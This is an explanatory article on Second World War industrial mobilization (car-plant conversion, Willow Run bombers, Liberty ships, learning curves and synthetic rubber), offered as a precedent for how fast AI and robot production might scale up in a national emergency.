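# Second World War mobilization as a precedent for rapid adoption of AI

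## How new technology normally spreads and what mobilization changes

In a mobilization, the state redirects a country's labour, industry and government to a war or a comparable emergency. The Second World War is the largest example. Between 1939 and 1945, the warring states converted car plants to make tanks and aircraft, drafted tens of millions of people, and brought radar, electronic codebreaking machines and the atomic bomb into use.

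Writers on artificial intelligence cite this record to estimate how much faster AI could spread through factories, offices and government departments than it would in peacetime if a war or national emergency made its adoption a national priority. The scenario *AI 2027*, for example, uses the wartime conversion of car factories as a yardstick for robot production. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, lists American fighter planes, tanks and synthetic rubber among its precedents. To judge how much we can learn from 1939–45, we first need to know roughly how fast new technology normally spreads and what exactly a state at war does differently.

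### Invention, production, adoption and diffusion

"Fast" can describe invention, production, adoption or diffusion. Invention ends with a working device or method, and production means making it in quantity. Adoption happens when an organization comes to rely on the technology in its ordinary work. Diffusion is the spread of adoption across an economy, an army or a government.

A state can greatly speed up one of these while barely affecting another. For example, it can buy ten thousand radio sets in a year but leave them in their crates because it lacks trained operators. The distinction matters a great deal for AI because production limits robots much more than software. As Denain and Rivière point out, a company can copy software almost instantly, but every robot has to be built from components in a factory. The output figures of the 1940s are therefore directly relevant to robots but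 much less relevant to AI for office work, where adoption is the slow part if there are enough computers to run it.

AI use has so far spread quickly, and a speaker in Epoch AI's podcast *AI in 2040* calls its diffusion "extraordinarily fast". But adoption in the sense that matters here requires much more than a clerk opening a chatbot. A tax office, for example, has adopted AI when it has shut down its old procedure and could not work without the new one.

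### The peacetime benchmark: factory electrification

The electrification of American factories is the usual benchmark for how fast new technology normally spreads. The Stanford economist Paul David made it famous in a 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer", in which he tried to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. Pethokoukis (2023) extended the comparison to AI in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*.

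Before electricity, a typical factory ran on one water wheel or steam engine. It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to rows of machines. According to *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (Devine, 1982), all the shafting turned all day, no matter how few machines were in use, and a single breakdown could stop a whole building.

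Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883. Two years later Frank Sprague, a former employee of Thomas Edison, introduced reliable motors of more than one horsepower. Devine's figures show how long the rest took:

| Year | Electric motors' share of power capacity for driving machines | Steam's share | Electric motor capacity (million horsepower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 78% | 0.02 |
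| 1899 | 5% | 81% | 0.5 |
| 1909 | 25% | 65% | 4.6 |
| 1919 | 53% | 39% | 15.6 |
| 1929 | 78% | 16% | 33.8 |

It took about 36 years to get from the first factory motor to a majority, and the motors alone did not bring the big gains. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and left the shafts and belts in place. In textile mills, one motor might drive more than a thousand looms. This could cut costs and dirt, but the factory worked as it had before. Later, firms split their machines into groups, each with a motor and a short shaft of its own. The shafts could come down only when every machine had its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. Engineers could then place machines in the order the work required, on a single floor, in a lighter building.

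David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, measure the result by total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. In Devine's index numbers, American manufacturing output rose 41 percent between 1909 and 1919, while hours of labour rose 25 percent and capital 71 percent. If labour counts for two-thirds of the inputs and capital for one-third (a common rule of thumb), combined inputs rose about 39 percent. Total factor productivity rose by only about 1 percent in ten years, since 1.41 divided by 1.39 is roughly 1.01. In the next decade output rose 64 percent while combined inputs fell slightly, so total factor productivity rose about 65 percent, or 5 percent a year. David and Wright's own estimates are similar. They find growth of under 1 percent a year for some three decades, then more than 5 percent a year from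 1919 to 1929, with an acceleration in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

In other words, by 1919 electricity already drove more than half of factory machinery by capacity, and the productivity figures had hardly moved.

David's main explanation for the delay in electrifying factories, which Pethokoukis quotes, was "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". Owners had little reason to demolish a working steam-era mill, and they had a reason to wait if they expected better motors the next year. According to David and Wright, electrification gained momentum only after 1914–17, when electricity rates fell substantially in real terms and large central power stations overtook the factories' own generators. Somebody also had to work out the details for many kinds of factory in many places, and the country had to build up a body of architects and engineers with experience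 of the work. Some older plants still used electric motors to turn line shafts in the 1960s.

Evidence from individual factories fits this account. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) uses records of North Carolina manufacturers from 1905 to 1926. Those that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not, so the technology was worth adopting. Factories near hydropower plants were more likely to adopt it, and the paper concludes that adoption was delayed partly because power transmission and financial markets had yet to develop.

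This benchmark is flawed, however, because the First World War falls in the middle of it. David and Wright do not credit electricity alone for the productivity gains of the 1920s. Real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. They link this rise to the end of mass immigration from Europe, which the war interrupted and American legislation then closed off. Higher labour costs coincided with a wider reorganization of factory work. Without the war, electrification might have been even slower.

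### What mobilization changes

Consider a factory owner in 1905 who declines to scrap a working steam plant. What would have changed that decision sooner?

Money is the obvious candidate for what mobilization changes. *Fiscal Planning for Total War* records that the American army and navy together spent less than $1 billion in every fiscal year between 1922 and 1935. In 1944 defence spending came to $97 billion. A government with a budget like that can pay for a new plant outright, so it no longer matters much whether the old one could run for another ten years.

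Money is not always enough to persuade factory owners to switch to military production, because they also have to worry about competitors. In a survey of the American war economy, Tassava describes executives who resisted conversion (changing an existing factory from civilian to military products) because they feared losing customers to firms that kept making civilian goods. Each might have been willing to switch if all did. A government can remove that fear by using its legal authority to stop civilian production across the whole industry, as the US government did with carmakers under its new War Production Board in 1942.

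Mobilization also changes how labour moves. American unemployment fell from 14.6 percent in 1940 to 1.2 percent in 1944, according to the official figures that Tassava reproduces. Over roughly the same period, the armed forces grew from under 500,000 people to 12 million, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (2020). Higgs, in *Wartime Prosperity*, puts those 12 million at about 18 percent of the total labour force and stresses that most of them served under duress. The draft took experienced workers from the factories, but it also left managers with little choice except to hire newcomers and reorganize jobs around them.

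A wartime government also tolerates more risk. A firm that invests in the wrong machine may go bankrupt, but a government that fears defeat will pay for several approaches to the same problem and abandon the ones that fail. Britain and the United States put major resources into the atomic bomb without knowing whether it would work.

The last change is a single agreed aim, which makes sacrifices easier to justify. Wartime unity was less complete than is popularly believed, though. Nearly everyone wanted to win, but somebody still had to decide whether steel went to tanks or ships. Tassava describes the early American agencies as divided between business executives, who still cared about profits and market position, and reform-minded officials from Roosevelt's New Deal, while the army and navy largely escaped civilian control.

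These measures would probably have sped up electrification a lot by overcoming owners' reluctance to scrap working plants and by expanding the supply of power. They would have helped less with know-how. A government cannot buy twenty years of experience in laying out electric factories, though it can pay for many attempts at once and make everyone copy the good ones.

### The war economy from 1939 to 1945

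Many of the numbers that writers on AI quote come from the American case, so its timeline follows. The shares below are defence spending, from *Government consumption expenditures and gross investment*, divided by the total in *Gross Domestic Product*. Both datasets are from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

| Year | Events | US defence spending (billion dollars) | Share of US GDP |
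|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | Germany invades Poland in September; the US stays neutral | 1.7 | 1.8% |
| 1940 | France falls in June; large-scale US rearmament begins | 2.8 | 2.7% |
| 1941 | US Lend-Lease aid to allies begins in March; Japan attacks Pearl Harbor in December | 15.4 | 11.9% |
| 1942 | US carmakers convert fully to war production | 53.5 | 32.2% |
| 1943 | US arms output nears its peak at the end of the year | 86.8 | 42.7% |
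| 1944 | Allied armies land in Normandy in June; US defence spending peaks | 97.3 | 43.3% |
| 1945 | Germany surrenders in May, Japan in September | 84.8 | 37.2% |

Tassava uses federal budget tables and gets a different figure for 1944, 36 percent, but the shape of the curve is the same. Britain and Germany started earlier, and in 1940 each was already spending about two-fifths of its national income on the war.

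Counted from mid-1940, arms output in the United States took about three and a half years to reach its peak, and the country was not yet at war during the first half of that period. Counting from Pearl Harbor shortens the climb to about two years, but it leaves out nearly all of the growth in 1941, when the defence share more than quadrupled.

The United States began mobilizing with millions of people out of work, so it could add war production without cutting civilian production by an equal amount. Estimates of the growth in total output differ. *Industrial Mobilization*, a history of the American effort, gives a rise in gross national product of 52 percent between 1939 and 1944, while FRED's *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)* shows 92 percent for the same years. *McNair Paper 50, Chapter 9*, a US military study, compares the 45 percent increase from 1941 to 1944 with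 a similar increase of 38 percent from 1921 to 1924, although the earlier growth was measured from a slump year. The study attributes the output of tanks and aircraft to massive conversion of existing industry and government money for new plants, which still seems right. An economy with full employment and busy factories would have to give up more civilian production to do the same.

When the emergency ended, so did the demand. American defence spending in 1946 was $28 billion, a third of the 1945 figure.

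### Five dates and two rates

To compare radar with penicillin, or either with AI, we need the same timeline for each. It only needs to cover when scientists knew the principle, when someone had a working prototype, when an organization first used the technology operationally, when it was in use at scale, and what happened after 1945.

For electric motors in American factories, the first four dates would be 1821, when Michael Faraday made a wire carrying a current rotate around a magnet; 1873, when, in Devine's chronology, a generator first drove a motor; 1883; and about 1919. The early dates help avoid the common mistake of crediting the war with an invention when the principle and a prototype both existed beforehand and the war only sped up production and adoption. What happened after 1945 shows whether the technology took hold in ordinary work, since an army can buy a machine in an emergency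 and drop it in peacetime.

The annual production multiplier measures how fast production grows. It is one year's output divided by the previous year's, so a factory that makes 10,000 engines one year and 28,000 the next has a multiplier of 2.8. Doubling time is how long output takes to double, which at a steady multiplier *m* is 12 × ln 2 / ln *m* months. A multiplier of 2 gives a doubling time of 12 months, and a multiplier of 2.8 gives about 8 months.

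The choice between annual multipliers and doubling times can change how a result sounds. Denain and Rivière put the annual multiplier for American fighter planes at 1.25 before the wartime demand shock (the sudden jump in what the government wanted and would pay for) and 2.8 after it, so growth sped up 2.2 times by that measure. The doubling time fell from about 37 months to about 8, which is more than four times as fast. Growth also looks more impressive by either measure when the starting quantity is tiny. Electric motor capacity in American factories grew thirtyfold between 1889 and 1899, doubling about every two years, but in 1899 motors still made up only 5 percent of the capacity driving the machines.

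## American car factories and shipyards turn to war production

In 1940 American factories built about 13,000 aircraft, fewer than half of them military. In 1944 they built more than 96,000 military aircraft, according to *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. The number of military aircraft built per year rose almost sixteenfold in four years, about doubling each year. Because the aircraft also became much larger, output by weight rose 45-fold, growing about 2.6 times each year and doubling about every nine months.

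Detroit stopped making cars and started making bombers and tanks, as the popular account says, but much of the work took place in new buildings with new tools, and it began well before car production ended. The car industry's main contribution was its engineers, its suppliers and its experience of mass-producing complicated things.

### Half-measures in 1940 and 1941

The car industry was an obvious source of capacity for war production. In 1940 it employed about 516,000 people, sold 3.7 million cars and used more steel, rubber and plate glass than any other civilian industry. *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026) estimates that only 8 percent of its workforce was then doing defence work.

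President Roosevelt put William Knudsen, the president of General Motors, in charge of organizing production, first in an advisory commission and from January 1941 in a new Office of Production Management. At first neither body had real power over private firms. Carmakers took some defence contracts but kept making cars, because car sales were recovering from the Depression and defence work required them to buy tools and buildings with little obvious use after the war.

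Aircraft makers did not want car companies in their business. The War Department used "educational orders", small contracts that paid a firm to learn how to make a weapon before the army needed it in bulk. The gunmaker Winchester estimated that one such order let it begin full production of the M1 rifle a year sooner. But *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, another chapter of the same official history, recounts that aircraft firms opposed educational orders for carmakers, and that the War Department respected their wishes until 1940. Money for such orders with Ford, Chrysler and Hudson, to prepare them to build heavy bombers, came only in 1941.

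In the summer of 1940 Congress appropriated $400 million for 4,000 aircraft, but seven weeks later the War Department had signed contracts for only 33. Manufacturers objected to a lower limit on profits and to tax rules under which, they said, a new factory would take 16 to 20 years to write off. They wanted to write factories off over five years, and Congress agreed in October. The government eventually paid almost 90 percent of the cost of expansion and conversion.

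Cutting car production took longer. In April 1941 Knudsen persuaded most of the industry to accept a 20 percent cut from August. The cut was measured against the record output of the previous twelve months, so the firms stood to lose few sales. A rival agency in charge of civilian supply thought this far too weak and announced a 50 percent cut without consulting Knudsen's staff. After much argument, Knudsen announced a compulsory cut of 43 percent for the year to July 1942. The decision was difficult because officials feared that car workers would lose their jobs before the defence jobs existed, and they did not know how much equipment the armed forces would need in total.

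### The last cars and the new plants

The bargaining ended after the attack on Pearl Harbor. At its first meeting, in January 1942, the new War Production Board told carmakers to stop making passenger cars once they had filled their January quotas, and the last cars left the lines in early February. Defence work in the industry grew 46 percent in the next two months. Wanek reports that an estimated 95 percent of the industry was working on defence by July.

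Six months is very fast for an industry of that size, but the figure may overstate how quickly it converted. Many of the plants dated from 1940 and 1941, and "working on defence" can include installing tools and training people. Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run had more than 22,000 workers in June 1942 but did not finish its first bomber until September.

"Conversion" is also an imprecise word, because in October 1941 car companies planned to do 62 percent of their defence work in new government-funded plants and only 38 percent in converted ones. Whether they could use existing plants depended largely on the product. Firms could make trucks and jeeps in car plants because these vehicles are similar to cars. Tanks needed a different factory layout and many more machine tools. The army had built just 35 tanks between 1920 and 1935, by hand and all to different designs, so there was no production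 line to copy. Knudsen asked Chrysler to make tanks in an entirely new plant. Factories run by car companies eventually made more than half of the country's 88,410 wartime tanks.

Early estimates of how much car-plant capacity could switch to war work ranged from 15 to 50 percent, with the industry's own figures at the low end. Robert Patterson, the undersecretary of war, later told Harry Truman's Senate committee that the carmakers had supplied inaccurate data. The committee noted that the companies changed their minds about their factories only when they could no longer make cars in them. There is no direct evidence that anyone misled the government on purpose, but the 15 percent estimate was probably too low.

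Those percentages refer to factory capacity, but machine tools, the lathes, presses and drills that cut and shape metal, were often a harder problem. Ford had to design 8,128 new ones just to make aircraft engines. Chrysler needed more than 7,000 for its engine plant in Chicago and had only three-quarters of them by late 1943, nearly two years after civilian car production ended.

### Tools, suppliers and managers

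Most American machine tools came from about 200 firms that averaged fewer than 100 employees. Every branch of the war economy ordered from them at once, and delivery times grew to between six and twelve months. The toolmakers hesitated to expand because they feared bankruptcy if the orders stopped. Customers made the delays worse by ordering tools only after signing their main contracts, and some hoarded machines that other plants needed.

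The government responded to the shortage by ordering machine tools before anyone had asked for them. Its Defense Plant Corporation, which also financed factories, built up a pool of tools that it could send wherever they were short. It set aside $235 million for tools in May 1941, and its orders peaked at $1.36 billion in 1942. This helped, but the machine tool industry was small, and money could increase the supply only as fast as the industry could grow. K. T. Keller, the president of Chrysler, recalled that the company's tank plant "never once had all of the machine tools" on its schedule.

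Suppliers were easier to find once car production stopped in 1942. Many of the small firms that could have made aircraft parts in 1940 had valuable connections with the car industry and did not want to risk taking on weapons work, but the shutdown left them little choice. By July 1943, more than 22,000 companies in 43 states were taking part in the car industry's defence contracts. Carmakers also shared patents and production methods through a joint council, which would have been very unlikely in peacetime. In the aircraft industry, subcontractors made roughly 30 percent of airframes by weight over the whole war.

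Experienced managers were scarcer. The five leading airframe companies averaged 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 at the end of 1943. According to a study quoted in *The Production Record*, the time it took to expand management and make the larger teams work was one of the main limits on the speed of the whole expansion.

### Willow Run

Ford's plant at Willow Run, west of Detroit, is probably the most famous conversion of the war, although Ford built it from scratch on farmland. The government first asked Ford only for parts for Consolidated Aircraft's four-engined B-24 bomber. Charles Sorensen, Ford's production chief, visited Consolidated in San Diego and found workers assembling aircraft outdoors, in sunshine hot enough to distort the parts. Ford then offered to build complete bombers on a moving line, according to *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, an online exhibit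 from The Henry Ford museum in Michigan, and Sorensen promised one an hour.

The army issued letters of intent in February 1941, and Ford broke ground in April. The first B-24 came out on 10 September 1942, almost 19 months after the letters. *Chronology*, a dated list of events at the plant, gives these dates and the employment figures below. The output figures come from the museum, except for the August 1944 figure and the total of 1,315 complete aircraft by the end of 1943, which come from History of War's *Liberator Production Pool*. That total is the basis for the November and December estimate.

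| Period | B-24s | Workers at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| June 1942 | 0 | 22,435 |
| September–December 1942 | 56 | |
| January 1943 | 37 | |
| February 1943 | 70 | 37,133 |
| March 1943 | 96 | |
| April 1943 | 146 | |
| May–October 1943 | about 100 a month | 42,506 (June, the peak) |
| November–December 1943 | about 160 a month | |
| April 1944 | 453 | |
| June 1944 | | 28,411 |
| August 1944 | 428 | |

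The estimate for May to October 1943 is based on the date of the 1,000th bomber, 3 November, and does not fit the museum's description of steadily rising output through the year. The spring counts may include kits of parts, which Ford shipped to Texas and Oklahoma for other firms to assemble. Alternatively, output may really have fallen, since the Army Air Forces confronted Ford in August over its repeated failure to meet schedules.

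In these first two years there was almost nowhere to live near the plant, and Detroit was 35 miles away. In August 1942 the Michigan State Police evicted workers who had camped nearby in crowded, unsanitary conditions. Federal agencies announced a permanent town of 6,000 homes in May, cut it to 2,500 in August and changed it to temporary housing in October. The first dormitories opened in February 1943, and the first family apartments in August, two months after employment had peaked. Under these conditions Ford kept losing workers it had just trained.

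The bomber's changing design was the other great difficulty. Ford relied on permanent fixtures and hard steel dies, each made for one exact shape. These could save a lot of labour. Consolidated spent 250 labour hours setting up a temporary frame to hold each centre wing section, and Ford's permanent frame cut that to one hour. But whenever the air force changed the aircraft, Ford had to change the tools. The initial design alone went through 372 modifications, which took 48,000 hours of engineering and 290,000 hours of retooling. Changes to the nose gun turret in 1943 took another 208,000 hours of retooling.

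Ford handled design changes by building the bombers in blocks, completing a set number to the old design while it prepared the line for the new one. A bomber left Willow Run every hour, but it was often not yet ready for combat. The air force sent aircraft from the factories to separate modification centres, which added guns, armour, radios and whatever else a particular theatre required. A heavy bomber might need hundreds of hours of work there, and at their peak the centres employed more than 45,000 people.

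The plant reached the promised rate in April 1944, when it made 453 bombers in 468 working hours. It ran two nine-hour shifts six days a week, so this was about 15 bombers per calendar day. By June the plant had a third fewer workers than a year earlier. Better methods explain part of that drop, but Ford had also agreed in April 1943 to move some of the work to subcontractors.

Ford took just over three years to get from the letters of intent to full-speed production, which did not last long. In September 1944 Ford was planning for 650 bombers a month when the government sharply cut its orders, because the war against Japan required the newer B-29. The last B-24 left the plant in June 1945. In all, Ford made 6,792 complete aircraft and 1,893 kits.

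According to *The Production Record*, Ford started later than most other airframe makers and needed more of their help than it had expected, but became the best example of mass production in 1944–45. In 1943, while Ford was still struggling, Consolidated's San Diego plant cut its labour per B-24 from 24,800 hours to 14,500. Highly specialized tooling allowed higher peak production, but its advantage depended on a stable design and a long war.

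### Liberty ships

American yards built about 2,700 Liberty ships, which were simple, standard cargo vessels. Many of the yards were new, like Willow Run. Workers assembled large sections on the ground, lifted them into place by crane and welded them together, whereas older yards had riveted ships plate by plate.

The first Liberty ship, the *Patrick Henry*, took 244 days from the laying of its keel to delivery at the end of 1941. By 1943 the average construction time was about six weeks. Labour per ship fell from more than a million hours to roughly half that.

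Neither the bombers nor the ships depended on a wartime invention, as their five dates show:

| | Bombers on a moving line | Prefabricated cargo ships |
|---|---|---|
| Principle known | 1913, Ford's line for cars | 1918, prefabricated ships in the First World War |
| Working prototype | 1939, first flight of the B-24 | 1941, similar ships for Britain |
| First operational use | September 1942, first Willow Run bomber | December 1941, first Liberty ship |
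| Use at scale | Spring 1944 | 1943 |
| After 1945 | Ford gave up the plant; another firm made cars there | Most emergency yards closed; private owners bought many of the ships |

For decades economists treated the Liberty ships as a textbook case of learning by doing, in which workers and managers get better at a job by repeating it. In a 1965 study, Leonard Rapping credited production experience with most of the fall in labour hours. But the yards were also acquiring more equipment. Thompson's *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001) accounted for this using investment records from the US National Archives, which considerably changed the estimated rate of learning. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) summarizes Thompson's result more bluntly, stating that the earlier studies had greatly overestimated learning and that most of the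 improvement came from extra capital.

Thompson also found that the yards gained some of their speed by sacrificing quality. Some of the welded hulls cracked. If a ship takes half the labour but is more likely to break, productivity has less than doubled. The Allies may well have been right to accept this, since they were losing ships to submarines.

The distinction matters for anyone who wants to repeat the feat. Workers learn by doing the job, but someone has to make and deliver the cranes and welding machines, and in 1942 other war industries wanted such equipment too.

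### The learning curve

Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer who later headed American aircraft production, described the general pattern in 1936. The cost of an aircraft fell by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. As a formula, this learning curve is

C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b)

where C(1) is the cost of the first unit, C(n) is the cost of the nth, and b measures how steep the curve is. If b is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, because 2^(−0.32) is about 0.8. After seven doublings, at the 128th unit, about 21 percent of the starting cost is left, since 0.8 multiplied by itself seven times is 0.21.

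The next seven doublings of cumulative output are much harder because they end at unit 16,384, so a new product can become cheaper very quickly in a mobilization, but an old one usually cannot. Willow Run had built 56 complete bombers by the end of 1942, and that total doubled almost exactly seven times before production ended.

Labour hours did fall steeply across the aircraft industry, as these figures from *The Production Record* show, but at very different rates:

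| Aircraft and plant | Labour hours, January 1943 | Labour hours, January 1944 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-47 fighter, Republic | 22,200 | 9,100 | 59% |
| C-46 transport, Curtiss | 113,000 | 49,500 | 56% |
| B-17 bomber, Boeing | 35,400 | 18,600 | 47% |
| B-24 bomber, Consolidated | 24,800 | 14,500 | 42% |
| B-25 bomber, North American | 14,800 | 10,700 | 28% |

A falling cost curve does not prove that building more of something makes it cheaper. In peacetime the cause can run the other way, because people buy more of a product when its price drops. Costs may also fall for reasons unrelated to how many units a factory has made, such as better materials or ideas from other industries. These effects are hard to separate because cumulative output usually grows so smoothly that it is closely correlated with time.

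Lafond and colleagues use the war to get around this. Demand depended mostly on battlefield needs rather than prices, and output rose sharply and then fell. Production of one Ford armoured car peaked in September 1943 and collapsed the following spring, yet labour hours per vehicle kept falling. They gathered 152 monthly series on labour productivity for aircraft, ships and Ford's vehicles, cost data for more than 500 military products, and price indices for ten categories of contract. They conclude that experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to the fall in costs.

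That greatly affects what a government can expect from a large order. Suppose costs fall by 20 percent per doubling, but experience accounts for only half of the decline, measured in logarithms. Each doubling then lowers costs by about 11 percent, and seven doublings leave 46 percent of the starting cost instead of 21. The rest of the saving comes with time, however fast the factory works. This is only an illustration, since the effect of experience varied a great deal between products. The wartime time trend may also include things a government can influence, such as firms sharing their methods.

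### Why the busiest plants improved most

The strongest evidence that demand itself raised productivity comes from aircraft plants. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2024) uses archival records to compare plants as their orders changed. The records include monthly reports to the air force from 61 plants that made 83 models, according to an earlier discussion paper version (Ilzetzki 2023). Each plant had to report the hours of direct labour that went into the last aircraft it delivered that month.

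The government sent orders to the plants it expected to deliver fastest, so simply comparing busy and idle plants would be misleading. Ilzetzki shows that plants with large orders had often begun improving before the orders arrived. He therefore uses an instrument, something that shifts demand at a plant but is otherwise unrelated to its productivity. For a plant that made fighters, the instrument is the number of fighters that all the other plants in the country made that month. Strategy determined whether the country needed more fighters or more bombers, and the efficiency of any one plant had little effect on that decision.

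In the discussion paper, a 1 percent rise in demand raised total factor productivity by about a third of a percent at the average plant. Plants running near capacity at the start of the war gained between 60 and 100 percent more than the others over the following year. The published abstract describes the same pattern without giving numbers, so the size of the effect may have changed. By the discussion paper's figures, a 10 percent rise in demand raised productivity by about 3 percent, and the rest of the extra output had to come from more workers and equipment and longer hours.

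The most crowded plants improved most because they had much more to gain from changing how they worked. A plant that runs one shift can meet a new order by adding a second, but a plant that already runs day and night has no such easy option. Ilzetzki finds that busy plants moved about 10 percent of their production hours to outside suppliers within six months of a jump in demand, while plants with spare capacity did not outsource more. Busy plants were also better at keeping absenteeism down, and some evidence suggests that they were quicker to replace near-handmade production with assembly lines.

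Profit was probably not the main motive. Most contracts reimbursed a firm's costs and added a fixed payment per aircraft, so a firm gained little by making each one more cheaply, though it did have to deliver on time.

Aircraft production in 1942 was an unusually favourable case, however. The industry was young, had barely tried mass production, and had priority for money and materials. The economic historian Alexander Field has found that productivity in American manufacturing as a whole fell during the war.

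## Synthetic rubber and penicillin as new industries

Field argues in *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (2026) that a shortage of rubber was one reason for that fall. Japan took Singapore in February 1942 and soon controlled nearly all the Asian plantations, which cut the United States off from 97 percent of its supply. About 70 percent of the country's rubber went into tyres. The national stockpile peaked in April at 634,000 tons, less than ten months' supply at the 1941 rate of use.

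There was almost no synthetic rubber or penicillin industry to convert. In 1941 American plants made only 231 tons of the synthetic rubber that would later go into most of the country's tyres. Penicillin was even further behind. Early that year, the Oxford scientists developing it ran out of the drug before they could cure their first patient. By 1944 both were being mass-produced.

### A known recipe with a missing ingredient

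Natural rubber consists of long chains of a small molecule called isoprene. Chemists can make a similar material from another small molecule, butadiene. Well before the war, the Russians were making butadiene from grain alcohol and the Germans from coal. As Streb recounts in *Can Politicians Speed Up Long-Term Technological Change?*, the German chemical company IG Farben developed Buna S in 1929 by combining butadiene with styrene. Buna S reached mass production in 1939.

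Standard Oil of New Jersey held the American rights to make synthetic rubber from styrene and butadiene. *Synthetic Rubber* (Solo, 1959), a study for a US Senate subcommittee, traces these rights to patent-sharing agreements with IG Farben, which the two companies ended in September 1939. The United States therefore had access to a tested recipe more than two years before it lost its supply of natural rubber. American firms already sold styrene, but nobody made butadiene in bulk because it had no other commercial use.

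Standard Oil raised the subject of synthetic rubber with the armed forces in January 1939, and in July 1940 a government committee recommended plants for 100,000 tons a year. The decision fell to Jesse Jones, a banker in charge of federal lending, who thought such plants a waste of public money. Jones cut the plan to 40,000 tons, then cancelled it in February 1941. After protests, he offered four demonstration plants of 2,500 tons each, with no butadiene plants to supply them. Knudsen got the 40,000 tons restored in May, but construction had not started on any butadiene plant when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. The government raised its target to 400,000 tons in January 1942 and about 700,000 in March.

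### Alcohol, oil and the Baruch committee

The cheapest butadiene would come from petroleum. According to Streb, making it from alcohol cost four times as much. But Standard Oil's petroleum process was untested on a large scale, and its plants were harder to build and competed with aviation fuel production for equipment and raw materials. Alcohol plants were simpler, and the country had surplus grain and many whisky distilleries. In January 1942 the War Production Board ordered the distilleries to switch 60 percent of their capacity to industrial alcohol.

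The government nevertheless chose oil for nearly all its butadiene. Solo blames the lack of independent technical staff, which left officials relying on the companies' proposals. Jones later told investigators, "I thought that all you could do with alcohol was to drink it." Senators from farm states pressed for a change, and in May the War Production Board raised the amount of alcohol-based Buna S to 220,000 tons a year.

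Congress wanted to go further and passed a bill to promote rubber from farm products. President Roosevelt vetoed it in August and appointed a committee under the financier Bernard Baruch, whose other members were the presidents of Harvard and MIT. Five weeks later, *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee* (Conant, Compton and Baruch, 1942) warned of "a military and a civilian collapse". The committee expected 631,000 tons of natural rubber to be available up to January 1944, against essential needs of 842,000 tons.

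The committee found that officials without technical knowledge were making technical decisions, and that nobody had taken up a Soviet offer to share ten years of experience. Even so, it advised against replacing any process already in the programme. It thought better processes would probably emerge before the plants had made much rubber, but the country could not wait for them. The committee asked for a single administrator with full authority, a Buna S target of 845,000 tons and petrol rationing to save tyres.

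The government paid about $700 million for 51 plants and kept ownership. Rubber, oil and chemical companies ran them in return for their costs plus a fee. At Institute, West Virginia, builders started on the rubber units in August 1942, and the first shipment left on 31 March 1943.

In the table, Streb's figures for Buna S stand beside Field's for total use of natural and synthetic rubber, converted to metric tons.

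| Year | Buna S output (metric tons) | Annual production multiplier | Rubber used (metric tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 231 | – | 794,000 |
| 1942 | 3,781 | 16 | 401,000 |
| 1943 | 185,175 | 49 | 496,000 |
| 1944 | 680,992 | 3.7 | 722,000 |
| 1945 | 730,914 | 1.1 | – |

ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008) has a figure about 5 percent higher for 1945.

Denain and Rivière use synthetic rubber as a precedent for robots, but the multiplier of 49 mostly reflects how little the country made in 1942. The time from decision to output is more informative. According to Solo, the companies told officials in the spring of 1941 that substantial production would take 24 to 30 months. Counted from January 1942, that estimate gives the first half of 1944, roughly when the programme reached full scale. So the emergency made the programme many times larger, but the work did not go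 much faster than the companies had predicted.

Most of the rubber made in 1943 depended on alcohol, which supplied 82 percent of that year's butadiene, according to Solo's figures. *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* (Field 2023, an earlier draft) lists the plants individually. The first large alcohol plant opened in February 1943 and by June 1944 had produced about a third more than its rated capacity. The largest oil plant opened a year later and ran at less than half its rated capacity in its first five months. The alcohol plants evidently avoided the slow start that is common in new plants.

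### How much of a triumph was it?

The programme's good reputation dates from the war. Time's *Rubber Toward a Triumph* described 250,000 tons of annual capacity about to enter production, all of it planned before the Baruch committee met. Field thinks the programme should never have been so urgent. In 1930 Dwight Eisenhower, then a little-known army major, warned that losing the sea route to Asia would quickly cause an acute rubber shortage. He proposed that the government subsidize 400,000 acres of guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber. Congress did not fund guayule until March 1942, when it voted $45 million. But the plants take four years to mature, and farmers eventually ploughed most of them under.

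Stockpiling natural rubber would have been simpler and cheaper than making synthetic rubber. Field calculates that the government could have matched the entire wartime output of synthetic by buying natural rubber at 20 cents a pound, for a total of $600 million, and stored it for another $180 million. Building the synthetic plants and running them for two years cost about $2.2 billion. The CIA's *Strategic Materials in World War II* likewise attributes the need for synthetic rubber to the failure to stockpile.

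Such large purchases could have raised the price, since the extra 1.34 million tons was more than the United States imported in all of 1941. But even at 30 cents a pound, the stockpile would have cost only half as much as the synthetic programme. Timing is a bigger problem, because the buying would have had to start well before most politicians expected war, and stored rubber lasts only three to five years.

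Field also complains that the plants delivered late. The Baruch committee hoped for 400,000 tons of Buna S in 1943 and warned that a four-month delay would cut this to under 200,000. Actual production was about 182,000 tons. In 1944 the plants produced more synthetic rubber than factories could use, but manufacturers still had to mix natural rubber into most products, and the blend took up to a third more labour to process. Large truck and aircraft tyres needed so much natural rubber that tyre makers were using about 90 percent of the permitted supply, according to Wilson's *Report of the Director of Rubber Programs* (1945). At the end of 1944 the country had less than 100,000 tons of natural rubber left.

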